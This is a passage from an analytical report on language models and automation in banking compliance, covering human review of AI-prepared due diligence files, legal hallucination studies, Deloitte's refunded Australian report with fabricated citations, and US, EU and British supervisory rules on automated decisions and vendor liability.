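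Rare errors are easier to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. If reviewers of due diligence files behaved the same way, an agent that got 10 percent of files wrong would leave 1.6 percent wrong after review, and one that got 1 percent wrong would leave 0.3 percent. A tenfold drop in the agent's error rate would therefore reduce the remaining errors only about fivefold. Checking a memo is a different task from finding tools in a picture, so the numbers would differ in practice.

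Argenti told American Banker that one argument for agents is that people are easy to fool and their instincts weaken towards the end of a shift. He is probably right, and he expects software and people to catch each other's mistakes. But tiredness also weakens people's review of the agents' work, especially if each reviewer has five to ten times as many files.

Even an attentive reviewer will struggle to recognise a fault that many files share. Suppose a bank's agents prepare 20,000 files a year for 50 reviewers and always overlook owners behind one country's holding companies. This affects 200 files a year, or four per reviewer. Each reviewer catches one of the four, corrects it like any other slip and moves on. Together they correct 50 files and approve the other 150, and nobody notices more than one example of the mistake. Analysts at UBS closed the misplaced retail alerts in much the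 same way.

The bank could find this fault from the same corrections if reviewers record what they changed and why. Sorting the 50 corrections by country would then show a single cause, and the bank could rerun all 200 files. It can also compare the agents' output across types of customer without relying on reviewers. If 15 percent of corporate files list an indirect owner but none from one country do, someone should look at that country's files.

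A bank can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting faulty files in their queue. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray display. Suppose a bank plants 200 faulty files over a year and reviewers catch 150, or 75 percent. If they also corrected 90 real errors that year, there were probably about 120 real errors in total, of which they missed 30. Planting errors also makes errors more common in the queue, which should keep reviewers more attentive. The estimate holds only if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which may not be the case because a bank will tend to plant the kinds of errors it has already thought of.

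Bandyopadhyay argues that banks should apply the same rigour to language models as to any other model they rely on. The American guidance on bank models, revised in 2026, does not cover language-model agents, so for now each bank has to decide how many files its staff should prepare from scratch, without seeing the agent's draft. This is the most expensive kind of check, but it is the only one here that shows what a person would have found alone.

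## Language models for tracking regulation: Deloitte's refunded report

Agents that prepare due diligence files follow a procedure that someone has to keep in line with the law. Developers have also built language-model systems to do this work by finding new rules, deciding which apply to the firm and matching them to its controls.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *ComplianceNLP* that financial institutions face over 60,000 regulatory events a year. Their system covers rules from the SEC, the EU's investment-services law MiFID II and the international bank capital standards, Basel III. It extracts the obligations and compares them with a firm's internal policies. Its F1 is 83.4 percent when errors from one step carry into the next. If precision and recall were equal, it would miss about one in six of the items it should find.

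Regulatory texts are hard to search because, as *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, rulebooks routinely state an obligation in one place and its conditions in another. Similarly, a search of the examiners' manual would miss FinCEN's relief from verifying a company's owners again at every new account, because the manual does not reflect it.

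### Invented rules and omitted rules

Suppose a regulator lowers the ownership threshold for beneficial owners from 25 to 10 percent, and a bank relies on a language model to report such changes. The model might report a rule that does not exist, such as a duty to collect every owner's tax return. Anyone who looks up the citation will find no such rule. If nobody looks, the bank annoys its customers with needless requests, but it probably doesn't breach its due diligence duties.

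The model might instead leave out the new threshold. Its weekly summary would look as good as usual, but from the day the rule took effect, the bank would miss every owner with between 10 and 25 percent, including the shareholder with 20 percent in the original machine-parts example. If 2,000 new corporate customers a year have such an owner, this one omission would cause 4,000 defective files in two years.

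In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. A reader can check an error of commission against the source, but can find an omission only by redoing the work. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court tasks, describes the same problem in summaries of judgments. When a summary's conclusion is right, a reader without the original has "little signal" that something essential is missing.

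### One word in an Australian statute

An Australian case, which did not involve AI, shows how long people can overlook an omitted rule. The Targeted Compliance Framework is a largely automated system that penalises unemployed people who fail to meet conditions for their benefits, such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, the law said the government "must" reduce or cancel a person's payment after persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", which required officials to consider whether the penalty was appropriate.

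Nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled a person's payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse for the decisive failure. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system unlawfully cancelled 964 people's payments before the employment department paused these cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost payments after the pause.

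The department's policy staff had assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers had assumed that the policy staff understood the amendment. The department believed that the new wording only reflected existing practice. Quality checks at both agencies missed the error. A reviewer who compared those decisions with the written procedure would have approved them, because the agencies had not updated the procedure either.

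A language model would probably have detected the change from "must" to "may". To identify why the change mattered, it would also have needed information about the agency's systems, not just the law, because the software cancelled payments automatically. A firm that wants a model to map new rules to its controls therefore needs an accurate description of those controls.

### Deloitte's review of the same system

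In December 2024, the department hired Deloitte's Australian firm for about A$440,000 to check whether the system complied with the law and the department's policies. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that did not exist. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, identified the errors, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

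According to correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent the department a list of citation errors in the report on August 22. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed; an apparently non-existent article by Carolyn Adams; and a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment in *Amato v Commonwealth*, according to CFO Dive. Storyboard18 wrongly reported that the case itself was invented.

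Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. At the end of the project, staff had used generative AI to shorten a summary of the Amato case and to complete and format the citations from a list of sources. They used ChatGPT and an in-house system running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models. Staff reviewed the in-house system's output and corrected some errors but missed others. The mistakes were introduced during what looked like clerical work after the analysis was finished, when a reviewer has little reason to recheck the sources.

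The department had agreed to AI for analysing computer code, but not for these tasks. It also disputed Deloitte's statement that the department had been told the cause of the errors, saying that nobody had mentioned AI. In October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and said that appropriate review processes "were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier letter, which said that the review had followed company policy.

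Deloitte's corrected version of 26 September 2025 changed footnotes, the reference list and the Amato summary, and disclosed the agreed use of AI on the code. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that another corrected version followed on 3 February 2026. Deloitte and the department both stood by the findings. The Ombudsman's separate investigation supports them, since it and Deloitte both concluded that the system risked producing unlawful outcomes.

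Deloitte refunded the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22 percent of the price. The Department of Finance, which manages the government's consultancy contracts, admitted that it learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), a release by The Greens, a political party that wanted a full refund.

The government then changed its consultancy templates, according to Department of Finance documents. Agencies must now state whether they allow AI. If they do, consultants must explain how they will use it, use only approved systems, check the output and keep detailed records. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) warns agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. The new checks should catch invented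 references but will not show what a model left out.

Two other governments have had similar trouble with Deloitte. In Canada, a healthcare report for a provincial government cited fake studies under real researchers' names, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). A watchdog later said it could not investigate the firm's use of AI (Brake, 2026, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*). *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Western Australia sought a refund in October 2026 for an AI-aided university report with fake references and wrong sums. Fake references probably dominate such stories partly because any outsider can look them up.

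### How often models get the law wrong

In a well-known Stanford study, commercial legal research tools that retrieve legal texts before answering gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent of queries. The most common error was citing a real source that did not support the claim.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) also found many errors in more recent tests of such systems. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* reports their results for eight combinations of search method and model, the newest model being GPT-5. Between 20 and 48 percent of answers about the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contained at least one unsupported or false claim. For questions in French about Luxembourg's civil law, the range was 8 to 46 percent. In one of the best systems, only 1.5 percent of the claims about the GDPR were faulty, but an average answer made 18 claims, so a fifth of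 its answers contained a fault. The systems also did badly on questions with a false premise. A compliance officer might ask such a question about an exemption that no longer exists.

Language models may now rarely invent statutes outright. *Place Matters* (2025) asked three models to name the most relevant law for legal problems set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Only 0.5 percent of the laws they named did not exist, but all three models chose the same law only about 40 percent of the time. Invention and misquotation remained common in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), where 14.8 percent of references to laws and 66.9 percent of references to precedents were wrong.

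A model that misses a rule can also cite the wrong one instead. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models to choose the summary that describes what a court decided in a cited case. Every question offered the option "none of these", and in 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct summary with a similar one from another case. On those questions, six text-generating models still picked a wrong summary 38 to 86 percent of the time, which fits the high guessing rates of some current models on factual questions. These were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may do better.

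Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one picked a wrong summary in 30 percent of those cases, but it also chose "none" for 26 percent of the questions that did have a correct answer. Accepting the best text-generating model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations. In regulatory work, questions on which the models disagreed would go to a compliance officer, who might find the rule that the search had missed.

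Even when a system has the right rule, its verdict may not depend on it. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five older open models to judge whether conduct complied with a rule, then altered the rule. Deleting it changed only about 5 percent of verdicts, and turning "must" into "must not" changed 7 percent. The four general-purpose models were right 90 to 92 percent of the time with the original rule, and almost as often without any rule. Sadhu and colleagues attribute much of this to easy cases that a model can decide without reading the rule. A system could therefore score well on such a test and still apply the old law after a change, so a bank should test it on cases where the old and new rules lead to different answers.

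### Tests that count omissions

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), another Stanford study, is the clearest test of omissions. It uses 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether a US state's unemployment insurance law contains a particular provision. Lawyers at the Department of Labor had compiled the answers, which takes a team over six months a year. The researchers tested two commercial tools and their own, STARA, which works through whole state codes while keeping track of definitions and cross-references.

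| Tool | Provisions found (recall) | "Yes" answers that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% |
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% |
| STARA | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 89% | 94% |

Lexis+ AI missed seven out of ten provisions. Westlaw AI missed few, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so a lawyer would have to check everything it reported. False reports are still the lesser problem when finding rules, because the lawyer can remove them but wouldn't know which provisions the tool had missed.

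Many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions that the government's lawyers had missed. On one question, the official list included ten states with a programme or law that helps unemployed people start businesses, and STARA found five more. The published percentages imply that the lawyers missed roughly one in six provisions, so a firm that replaces its staff's search with a good tool may well miss fewer rules. But the comparison favours STARA, because the researchers corrected the answer key only where it disagreed with their own tool. The corrected recall also leaves out any provision that both STARA and the lawyers missed.

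In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), a system using an older OpenAI model left out 22 percent of the points in the reference answers to questions about the GDPR. Its search had failed to retrieve the text behind 18 percent of all the points, so a better writing model alone would not fix most of the omissions. Das and colleagues argue that in legal work a wrong statement can do more harm than a missing detail. That is reasonable for advice to a citizen, but a bank that doesn't know about a duty will keep breaching it.

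Having another model check the work may not help much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, found that models used as checkers are much better at verifying what a note contains than at noticing what is missing. Better instructions improved detection and halved the false alarms.

A firm can find some omissions by recording a decision on every item a regulator publishes, including "does not apply", and comparing that record with the regulator's list. Staff can then review a sample of the "does not apply" decisions, much as banks test activity that falls below their alert thresholds.

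Comparing two separate searches can also show roughly how many rules both missed. Suppose a lawyer finds 80 rules that apply to the firm and a program finds 70, with 56 on both lists. The program found 70 percent of the lawyer's rules, so it probably found about 70 percent of all the rules that apply, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 94, leaving about six that neither found. This estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same obscure rules. Two language models are likely to do that, so one of the searchers should be a person.

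### Penalties so far

The nearest evidence on penalties comes from courts, which have fined lawyers, ordered them to pay fees and referred them to the bar for citing invented cases. Demir cites a public tracker that had counted 2,203 court matters with AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support. Williams gives a count of over 2,293. Not all of these matters led to sanctions.

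Courts are unusually good at finding such errors because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation. Judges can also spot some omissions because they know the law. Williams cites a New York judge who said a major problem with AI-generated filings is that they ignore the state's controlling appellate decisions. A bank's internal list of new rules has no opposing lawyer to check it.

None of the regulatory penalties described so far was imposed because a language model missed or misread a rule. Such a case may exist but could be hard to recognise, because the regulator would probably describe the missed rule as a gap in the firm's programme and might not mention the model in its order.

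## What supervisors accept: the American revisions of 2026 and the European rules

Supervisors in the United States, the EU and Britain do not publish an acceptable failure rate for software that checks customers or reviews alerts. The closest equivalent is NIST's limits on errors in online identity checks, which do not bind banks. The rules instead cover a firm's conduct, such as how it tests a system, what it does about the faults it finds and who is responsible for them. In 2026, American regulators rewrote some of these rules and proposed rewriting others.

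### Each bank chooses its own threshold

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, which covers how banks test, approve and monitor the models they rely on. They also replaced a 2021 statement on how that guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice from development to daily use. A bank ranks each model by its purpose and by how much of the business depends on its output. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements generally count as riskier, so a model that scores alerts would normally get close scrutiny. Developers test the model, for example on data from a later period than the data used to build it. Independent experts then examine its design and results, and they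 need enough standing in the bank to force changes. After launch, the bank keeps comparing the model's output with actual outcomes.

If results persistently fall outside the bank's "established performance thresholds", the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model. The bank sets these thresholds itself, and the agencies suggest no figure. A bank can easily check a model that predicts loan defaults, because it sees whether borrowers repay. It doesn't find out whether a monitoring model was right about the customers it never flagged. A bank could set a maximum miss rate of 0.5 percent and appear to meet it for years because nobody checked for missed cases, so such a limit is useful only if the bank also does below-threshold testing.

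The agencies also ask banks to consider their models together, including shared data and assumptions that could distort several models at once. This is as close as the guidance comes to distinguishing systematic errors from random ones.

Compliance with the guidance is voluntary, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank may need it if it relies heavily on complex models. Community Federal is far below that line, but the OCC could still act against it over its alert-closing program because the Bank Secrecy Act applies to banks of every size.

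The guidance also excludes many of the tools that compliance departments use. It covers methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, but not simple arithmetic or rule-based software that does not use such theories. A rule that flags $30,000 of cash deposits within 15 days is therefore probably excluded. A system that learns from past investigations, like HSBC's, is covered. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance does not cover a language-model agent that prepares due diligence files. The agencies refer banks to their general risk management for all excluded tools.

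There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because a vendor can replace a language model at short notice, the same file can produce different answers on two runs, and guidance written for statistical models would handle neither problem well. But much of the guidance would still apply to agents. A bank can test an agent on files with known answers, set a threshold and test again after each change. Leaving agents out means examiners and banks have no common starting point for the tools whose errors they know least about. The agencies promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, which would collect comments but set no standard.

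### FinCEN's line between design and operation

FinCEN's proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programmes, published in April 2026, would set a formal threshold for major action against a bank. It separates "establishing" a programme from "maintaining" it. To establish one, a bank would have to design risk-based controls, arrange independent testing, appoint a compliance officer in the United States and train its staff. To maintain it, the bank would have to carry out that design "in all material respects".

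FinCEN's proposed rule would generally limit its action over a bank's properly established programme to "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. The same limit would apply to significant supervisory actions by bank regulators using authority delegated by FinCEN. The OCC, the FDIC and the regulator of credit unions published parallel proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). All of these were still proposals in late October. FinCEN plans to allow 12 months between issuing the final rule and applying it, so banks could not rely on it before December 2027 even if FinCEN issued it this month.

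Like the examiners' manual, FinCEN's proposal (2026) accepts that banks will miss some illicit transactions, but it does not say what share. Its examples of material failures include staff consistently ignoring warnings because the bank no longer has enough resources, data problems that seriously weaken the controls, and a monitoring system that misses "material volumes or types of transactions". The word "types" is important for automated systems because a program can miss one type completely and still catch nearly all of the total.

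A bank would face major action over a fault in how its controls operate only if the result was significant or systemic. That threshold would not protect a bank whose controls were not reasonably designed. FinCEN gives the example of a firm that keeps treating a new kind of customer as low-risk after its own tests show that those customers are high-risk. By contrast, a changed label that stops some wires from reaching the monitoring system looks like an operating fault, so the threshold would apply.

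Software often blurs this distinction, because an alert cutoff is part of a system's design but the system applies it every day. A bank with a badly set cutoff would want to call the result an operating fault, while FinCEN could call it a design fault that the bank should have corrected. FinCEN would also require a bank to update its design when the bank's risks change significantly, so a design that was adequate at launch can stop being adequate.

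The protection has other limits. It would cover only banks, so it would not have helped the brokers Merrill Lynch and UBS Financial Services. FinCEN asked for comments on extending it. It would apply only to actions based on the programme rule, so banks would still have a separate duty to report suspicious transactions. It would not affect criminal liability or OFAC's strict liability for sanctions violations, which comes from other laws.

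### Credit for using AI

Under the proposal, FinCEN's director would weigh several factors before acting against a bank or commenting on another regulator's planned action. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says one factor is whether the bank uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme. Buying an AI system would therefore not be enough. The proposal refers to "demonstrable outputs", which a bank could hardly provide without measuring what its system finds and misses.

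FinCEN also promises that responsible experiments with new technology will not, by themselves, increase the risk of enforcement. This promise builds on a joint statement from December 2018, in which FinCEN and the bank regulators said they would not automatically treat a bank's existing system as deficient because an AI system found suspicious activity that the existing one had missed. A bank in HSBC's position needs that assurance because a better system shows how much the existing one missed, and a cautious lawyer might otherwise advise against comparing the two.

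Despite this assurance, a bank must still act on what it learns. FinCEN lists independent tests, internal reports, examiners' comments and employees as ways a bank can become aware of a problem, and says a bank that does not reasonably address such warnings risks action. A bank that finds a gap through an experiment is safe only if it then closes the gap and reviews the cases that went through it.

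The agencies also disagree somewhat about testing. FinCEN shares banks' concerns that model risk management may be too burdensome and poorly suited for anti-money-laundering systems, and it intends to discuss this with the bank regulators. The bank regulators' revised guidance, issued ten days after FinCEN announced its proposal, made the principles more flexible but still generally treats models built to meet regulatory requirements as higher-risk. Less validation would make it cheaper to adopt a better system, but it would also remove one of the few routine checks by people outside the development team on what a system misses.

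### Smarter supervision or weaker supervision

Haque (2026) reports in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* that banks and regulators have argued over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker. In defense of the overhaul, FinCEN argues that banks know their own customers and risks better than the government does, and should spend less on low-risk customers so they can watch high-risk ones more closely. If supervisors could punish any missed case, a bank's safest policy would be to flag almost everything. Investigators would then have less time for each real case, and more innocent customers would have their payments stopped.

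The threshold itself is a modest change. As Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out, it would mostly write FinCEN's existing enforcement policy into a rule. It also might not have spared the banks that paid the largest recent fines, because their failures look systemic under any reading. The OCC found that Bank of America had failed to monitor trillions of dollars in transactions properly, and that American Express's bank had barely covered its main business.

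The more serious objection is that, under the proposal, examiners would start with more deference to a bank's view of its own risks. FinCEN does not want examiners or auditors to replace a bank's judgement with their own, though examiners could still ask whether the process behind an assessment was reasonably designed. American Express's bank misjudged its own risks, and a mistaken assessment produces systematic errors in everything that relies on it.

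The proposal also gives no number or firm definition for "significant", and FinCEN asks whether banks need the term clarified. A numerical threshold would work badly. It could overlook a small bank that misses 40 transactions in a year, all from one customer who launders drug money, and flag a large bank that misses 40,000 harmless transactions because of a formatting error. That is a fair argument for keeping the term open, but an open term gives a bank little help in deciding when to stop and repair a system.

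Examiners could still comment informally on smaller faults, because FinCEN excludes such comments from its definition of a significant supervisory action, but banks might not act on them. The FCA warned Starling in writing about its sanctions screening, and the gap remained for almost two more years. Even two years after signing a formal order, Bank of America had not completed most of the significant repairs. These cases suggest that informal warnings work poorly when repairs are expensive, although nobody can count the faults that banks fixed quietly after a comment.

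Another change would normally require bank regulators to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a significant action, which may lead to more penalties. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Proposed Rule Revising the AML Program Requirements for Financial Institutions* notes that FinCEN concluded only two anti-money-laundering actions in 2025, compared with an estimated 35 by other regulators, state officials and the Justice Department. If FinCEN saw every planned action by a bank regulator, it could add its own penalty to many more of them. The 30-day wait would matter little, since the gaps at Starling and UBS lasted for years.

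### What the international review adds

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, published its evaluation of the United States in December 2026. FATF (2026) assessed American measures as they stood during a visit in March, before FinCEN made its proposal, so it does not evaluate the new threshold.

FATF's conclusions about the United States were still unfavourable. FATF and two partner bodies found the country falling short against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*). The vulnerabilities were poor transparency about companies and weak regulation of professionals outside the financial sector (PYMNTS, 2026, *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps*). FATF rated ownership transparency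 "Low" and placed the country in enhanced follow-up, a closer form of monitoring (Pycraft, 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*).

Supporters of FinCEN's proposal can rightly reply that these gaps lie mostly outside banks, but banks still have to work around them. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners to the federal government. If the importer of machine parts is an American company that leaves an owner off its form, or if an agent misreads an ownership register, the bank has no federal filing to check against. Weak ownership records therefore deprive banks of an independent source, which is one of the best checks on such errors.

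This is a better argument for improving ownership data than for punishing every small fault at a bank. FinCEN also proposed separate revisions to the customer due diligence rules on 17 November. FDIC (2026) welcomed the proposal for giving banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats. Comments are due 60 days after its formal publication.

### When a person must take part in the EU

Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks and other covered firms to make decisions through automated processes or AI systems on three conditions. The system may use only data the firm obtained through customer due diligence, including monitoring. Customers must be able to get an explanation of a decision and challenge it, unless the decision concerns a report of suspicion. Certain decisions also need "meaningful human intervention" to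 make sure they are accurate and appropriate.

That last condition covers decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to increase or reduce the due diligence on a customer. Because it applies to approvals as well as rejections, an agent that opened a private bank account in under a minute, with no employee involved, would not comply.

The Regulation does not define how much intervention is meaningful. A bank that opens 100,000 accounts a year and spends ten minutes on each needs about 16,700 hours of work, or roughly ten full-time employees. At one minute each, it needs only one employee, who could do little except agree with the software. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies heavily on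 it. By that reasoning, an employee who approves whatever the software recommends is probably not intervening meaningfully.

Closing an alert is not on the list, so a program could dismiss thousands of transaction alerts without a person reading them, provided this did not amount to one of the listed decisions. The human-intervention rule protects customers from a refusal that no person has considered, and it gives an employee a chance to stop the bank from taking on a bad customer. It does much less to prevent missed suspicious payments, which caused most of the penalties at Merrill Lynch and Bank of America. A European firm's general duties to monitor customers and report suspicion still apply to those payments.

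Human review also works better for some errors than others. Reviewers have a fair chance of catching a random mistake in a single file. But if an agent overlooks the same kind of owner in 200 files spread over 50 reviewers, each reviewer may catch a case without recognising the pattern. The Regulation requires a person for each decision, but this does not ensure that anyone compares the decisions.

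### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, and most compliance software is not high-risk. The usual comparison of a selfie with a passport is exempt because it only confirms a claimed identity. Searching a new face against all existing customers is probably exempt too. Although it does more than confirm an identity, the Act's definition of remote biometric identification covers systems that identify people without their active involvement, and an applicant who takes a selfie is actively involved.

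Software that assesses whether a person is creditworthy is on the list of high-risk systems, with an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. Transaction monitoring against money laundering is not on the list. A bank could therefore have to meet the high-risk duties for a model used to refuse someone a loan, but not for one that prompts an employee to close that person's account.

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems of the kinds discussed here. Even when the duties apply, Article 15 will require an "appropriate" level of accuracy and make providers state their systems' accuracy in the instructions, but it sets no minimum. A customer harmed by a false alarm in a bank's monitoring will therefore get more protection from Article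 76 of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation and from data protection law than from the AI Act.

### British rules and the responsible manager

Britain has taken the least specific approach. The FCA does not plan special rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including the duty it enforced against Starling to organise controls with reasonable care. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in December 2025 that the regulator would not come after firms every time something went wrong with AI. That general assurance gives firms no error rate to aim for.

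The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 bar a supervisor from fining a firm under them if it is satisfied that the firm took all reasonable steps and exercised all due diligence to comply. A firm whose tested system misses a few cases could rely on this. Starling could hardly have done so for its sanctions screening, because it never formally tested the system.

British law also requires each bank to give named senior managers defined areas of responsibility, and one of them usually answers for the bank's defences against financial crime. When the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Neither a faulty model nor the manager's inability to explain its mathematics is enough by itself to justify a penalty.

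The nearest precedent for software comes from an ordinary IT project. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier properly before a disastrous move to a new system in 2018. A manager who let an AI agent close alerts without asking for test results could be accused of a similar failure.

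It is still unclear how much managers must understand about the AI systems they are responsible for. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for their wait-and-see approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much assurance senior managers need about these systems. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in force since 2024, larger banks should make a senior manager accountable for their models. Unlike the revised American guidance, these principles do not exclude generative AI.

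Britain also gives firms more freedom than the EU does to make decisions entirely by software. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets them make more decisions this way, as long as customers can contest the result and have a person review it. Tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. In many cases, then, a British customer has to ask for the human review that the EU will require from the start.

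### Two models with the same miss rate

Suppose an AI system reviews 40,000 alerts a year at a bank, and 2,000 of them deserve a suspicious activity report. The system closes 36,000 alerts, including ten that deserve a report, so it misses 0.5 percent of the 2,000. Those ten misses could be scattered at random. They could also all come from one type of alert, such as transfers through a particular kind of payment company, because the system closes all 100 alerts of that type even though ten deserve a report.

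A bank that reviews 1,000 closed alerts chosen at random has about a three-in-four chance of finding none of the ten misses, whichever version it uses. If it instead sorts the closed alerts into 50 types and reviews ten of each, it reads only 500 and has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one miss of the type that the second version ignores. Sorting doesn't help it find random misses. Because the systematic fault takes far fewer reviews to find, a bank that fails to find it will have a harder time arguing that it took reasonable care.

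| Rule | Misses at random | Misses one whole type |
|---|---|---|
| US programme standard today | Major action unlikely if the process is sound | Risk grows with the importance of the type and with what the bank knew |
| FinCEN's proposal | Probably "isolated" or "immaterial" | Could be a failure to capture a material type; no protection if the bank knew and did not redesign |
| EU from July 2027 | Could count as repeated breaches | Easier to call systematic |
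| Britain | A good case for the due-diligence defence | Defence depends on whether the bank tested by type |
| American and British sanctions law | Liable for each prohibited payment | Liable for each prohibited payment |

The entries are judgements about how supervisors would probably apply the texts, since none of the rules addresses such a comparison. The EU entry rests on the directive that accompanies the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which requires member states to provide fines for "serious, repeated or systematic" breaches, whether deliberate or negligent. For banks, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 10 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. Ten scattered failures to report are "repeated" if the word is read literally, so the wording is stricter than FinCEN's. A supervisor would still have to show negligence, which is difficult if the bank tested its system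 well and every miss had a different cause.

In the United States, ten missed reports a year would hardly be a material volume, but the type of report missed could be material, particularly if it corresponds to a risk the government has told banks to prioritise. If the bank reviews those alerts, finds that one in ten is real, and still lets the system keep closing them, its own sample becomes evidence against it, as Merrill Lynch's did, and FinCEN could treat this as a design fault.

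The second version's ten misses could also grow into the hundreds the next year, because launderers who notice the gap can send more money through it. A bank that reports only its overall miss rate to its supervisor would give the same figure for both versions in the first year.

The system might also miss a type of crime that nobody had yet recognised. Sorting alerts would not help if the bank had no reason to separate that type from others. The British defence would then probably succeed, and FinCEN would struggle to show reckless disregard, but sanctions law would still treat each prohibited payment as a violation.

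## Who pays when a model's or a vendor's output is wrong

When software from an outside supplier gets a compliance check wrong, the regulator fines the firm that used it. The firm can try to recover the money from the supplier or an insurer, but it gets very little back under the usual contracts and policies.

Suppose a bank pays a vendor $2 per file to check 100,000 customer files a year, or $200,000 in total. A fault in the vendor's software causes errors in 1,000 files and costs the bank $50 million, made up of a $35 million fine, $10 million for consultants and rework, $3 million for lawyers and $2 million for customers' claims.

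### The firm keeps the duty

Merrill Lynch relied on its parent's alert software, but the SEC found that Merrill had "retained all responsibility" for meeting the rules. American bank supervisors likewise wrote in their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers that a bank must meet the same legal duties whether it does the work itself or uses a supplier. In Ireland, Coinbase Europe paid the fine for faults in monitoring software that its American sister company ran.

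The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will apply from July 2027. Its *Article 18 Outsourcing* (2024) lets a firm outsource tasks if it notifies its supervisor first, but explicitly keeps the firm "fully liable" for what the provider does or fails to do. The firm must regularly check the provider's work and be able to show the supervisor that it understands the provider's approach. That will be hard to show for a bank whose vendor treats its model as a trade secret.

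Article 18 also lists six tasks that a firm may not outsource, including deciding a customer's risk rating, deciding to accept the customer and approving the criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. A vendor can supply a risk score, but the bank has to make the decision. It is less clear whether a bank that accepts every score without reviewing it has outsourced the decision. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, AMLA, must issue guidelines on outsourcing by the time the Regulation applies.

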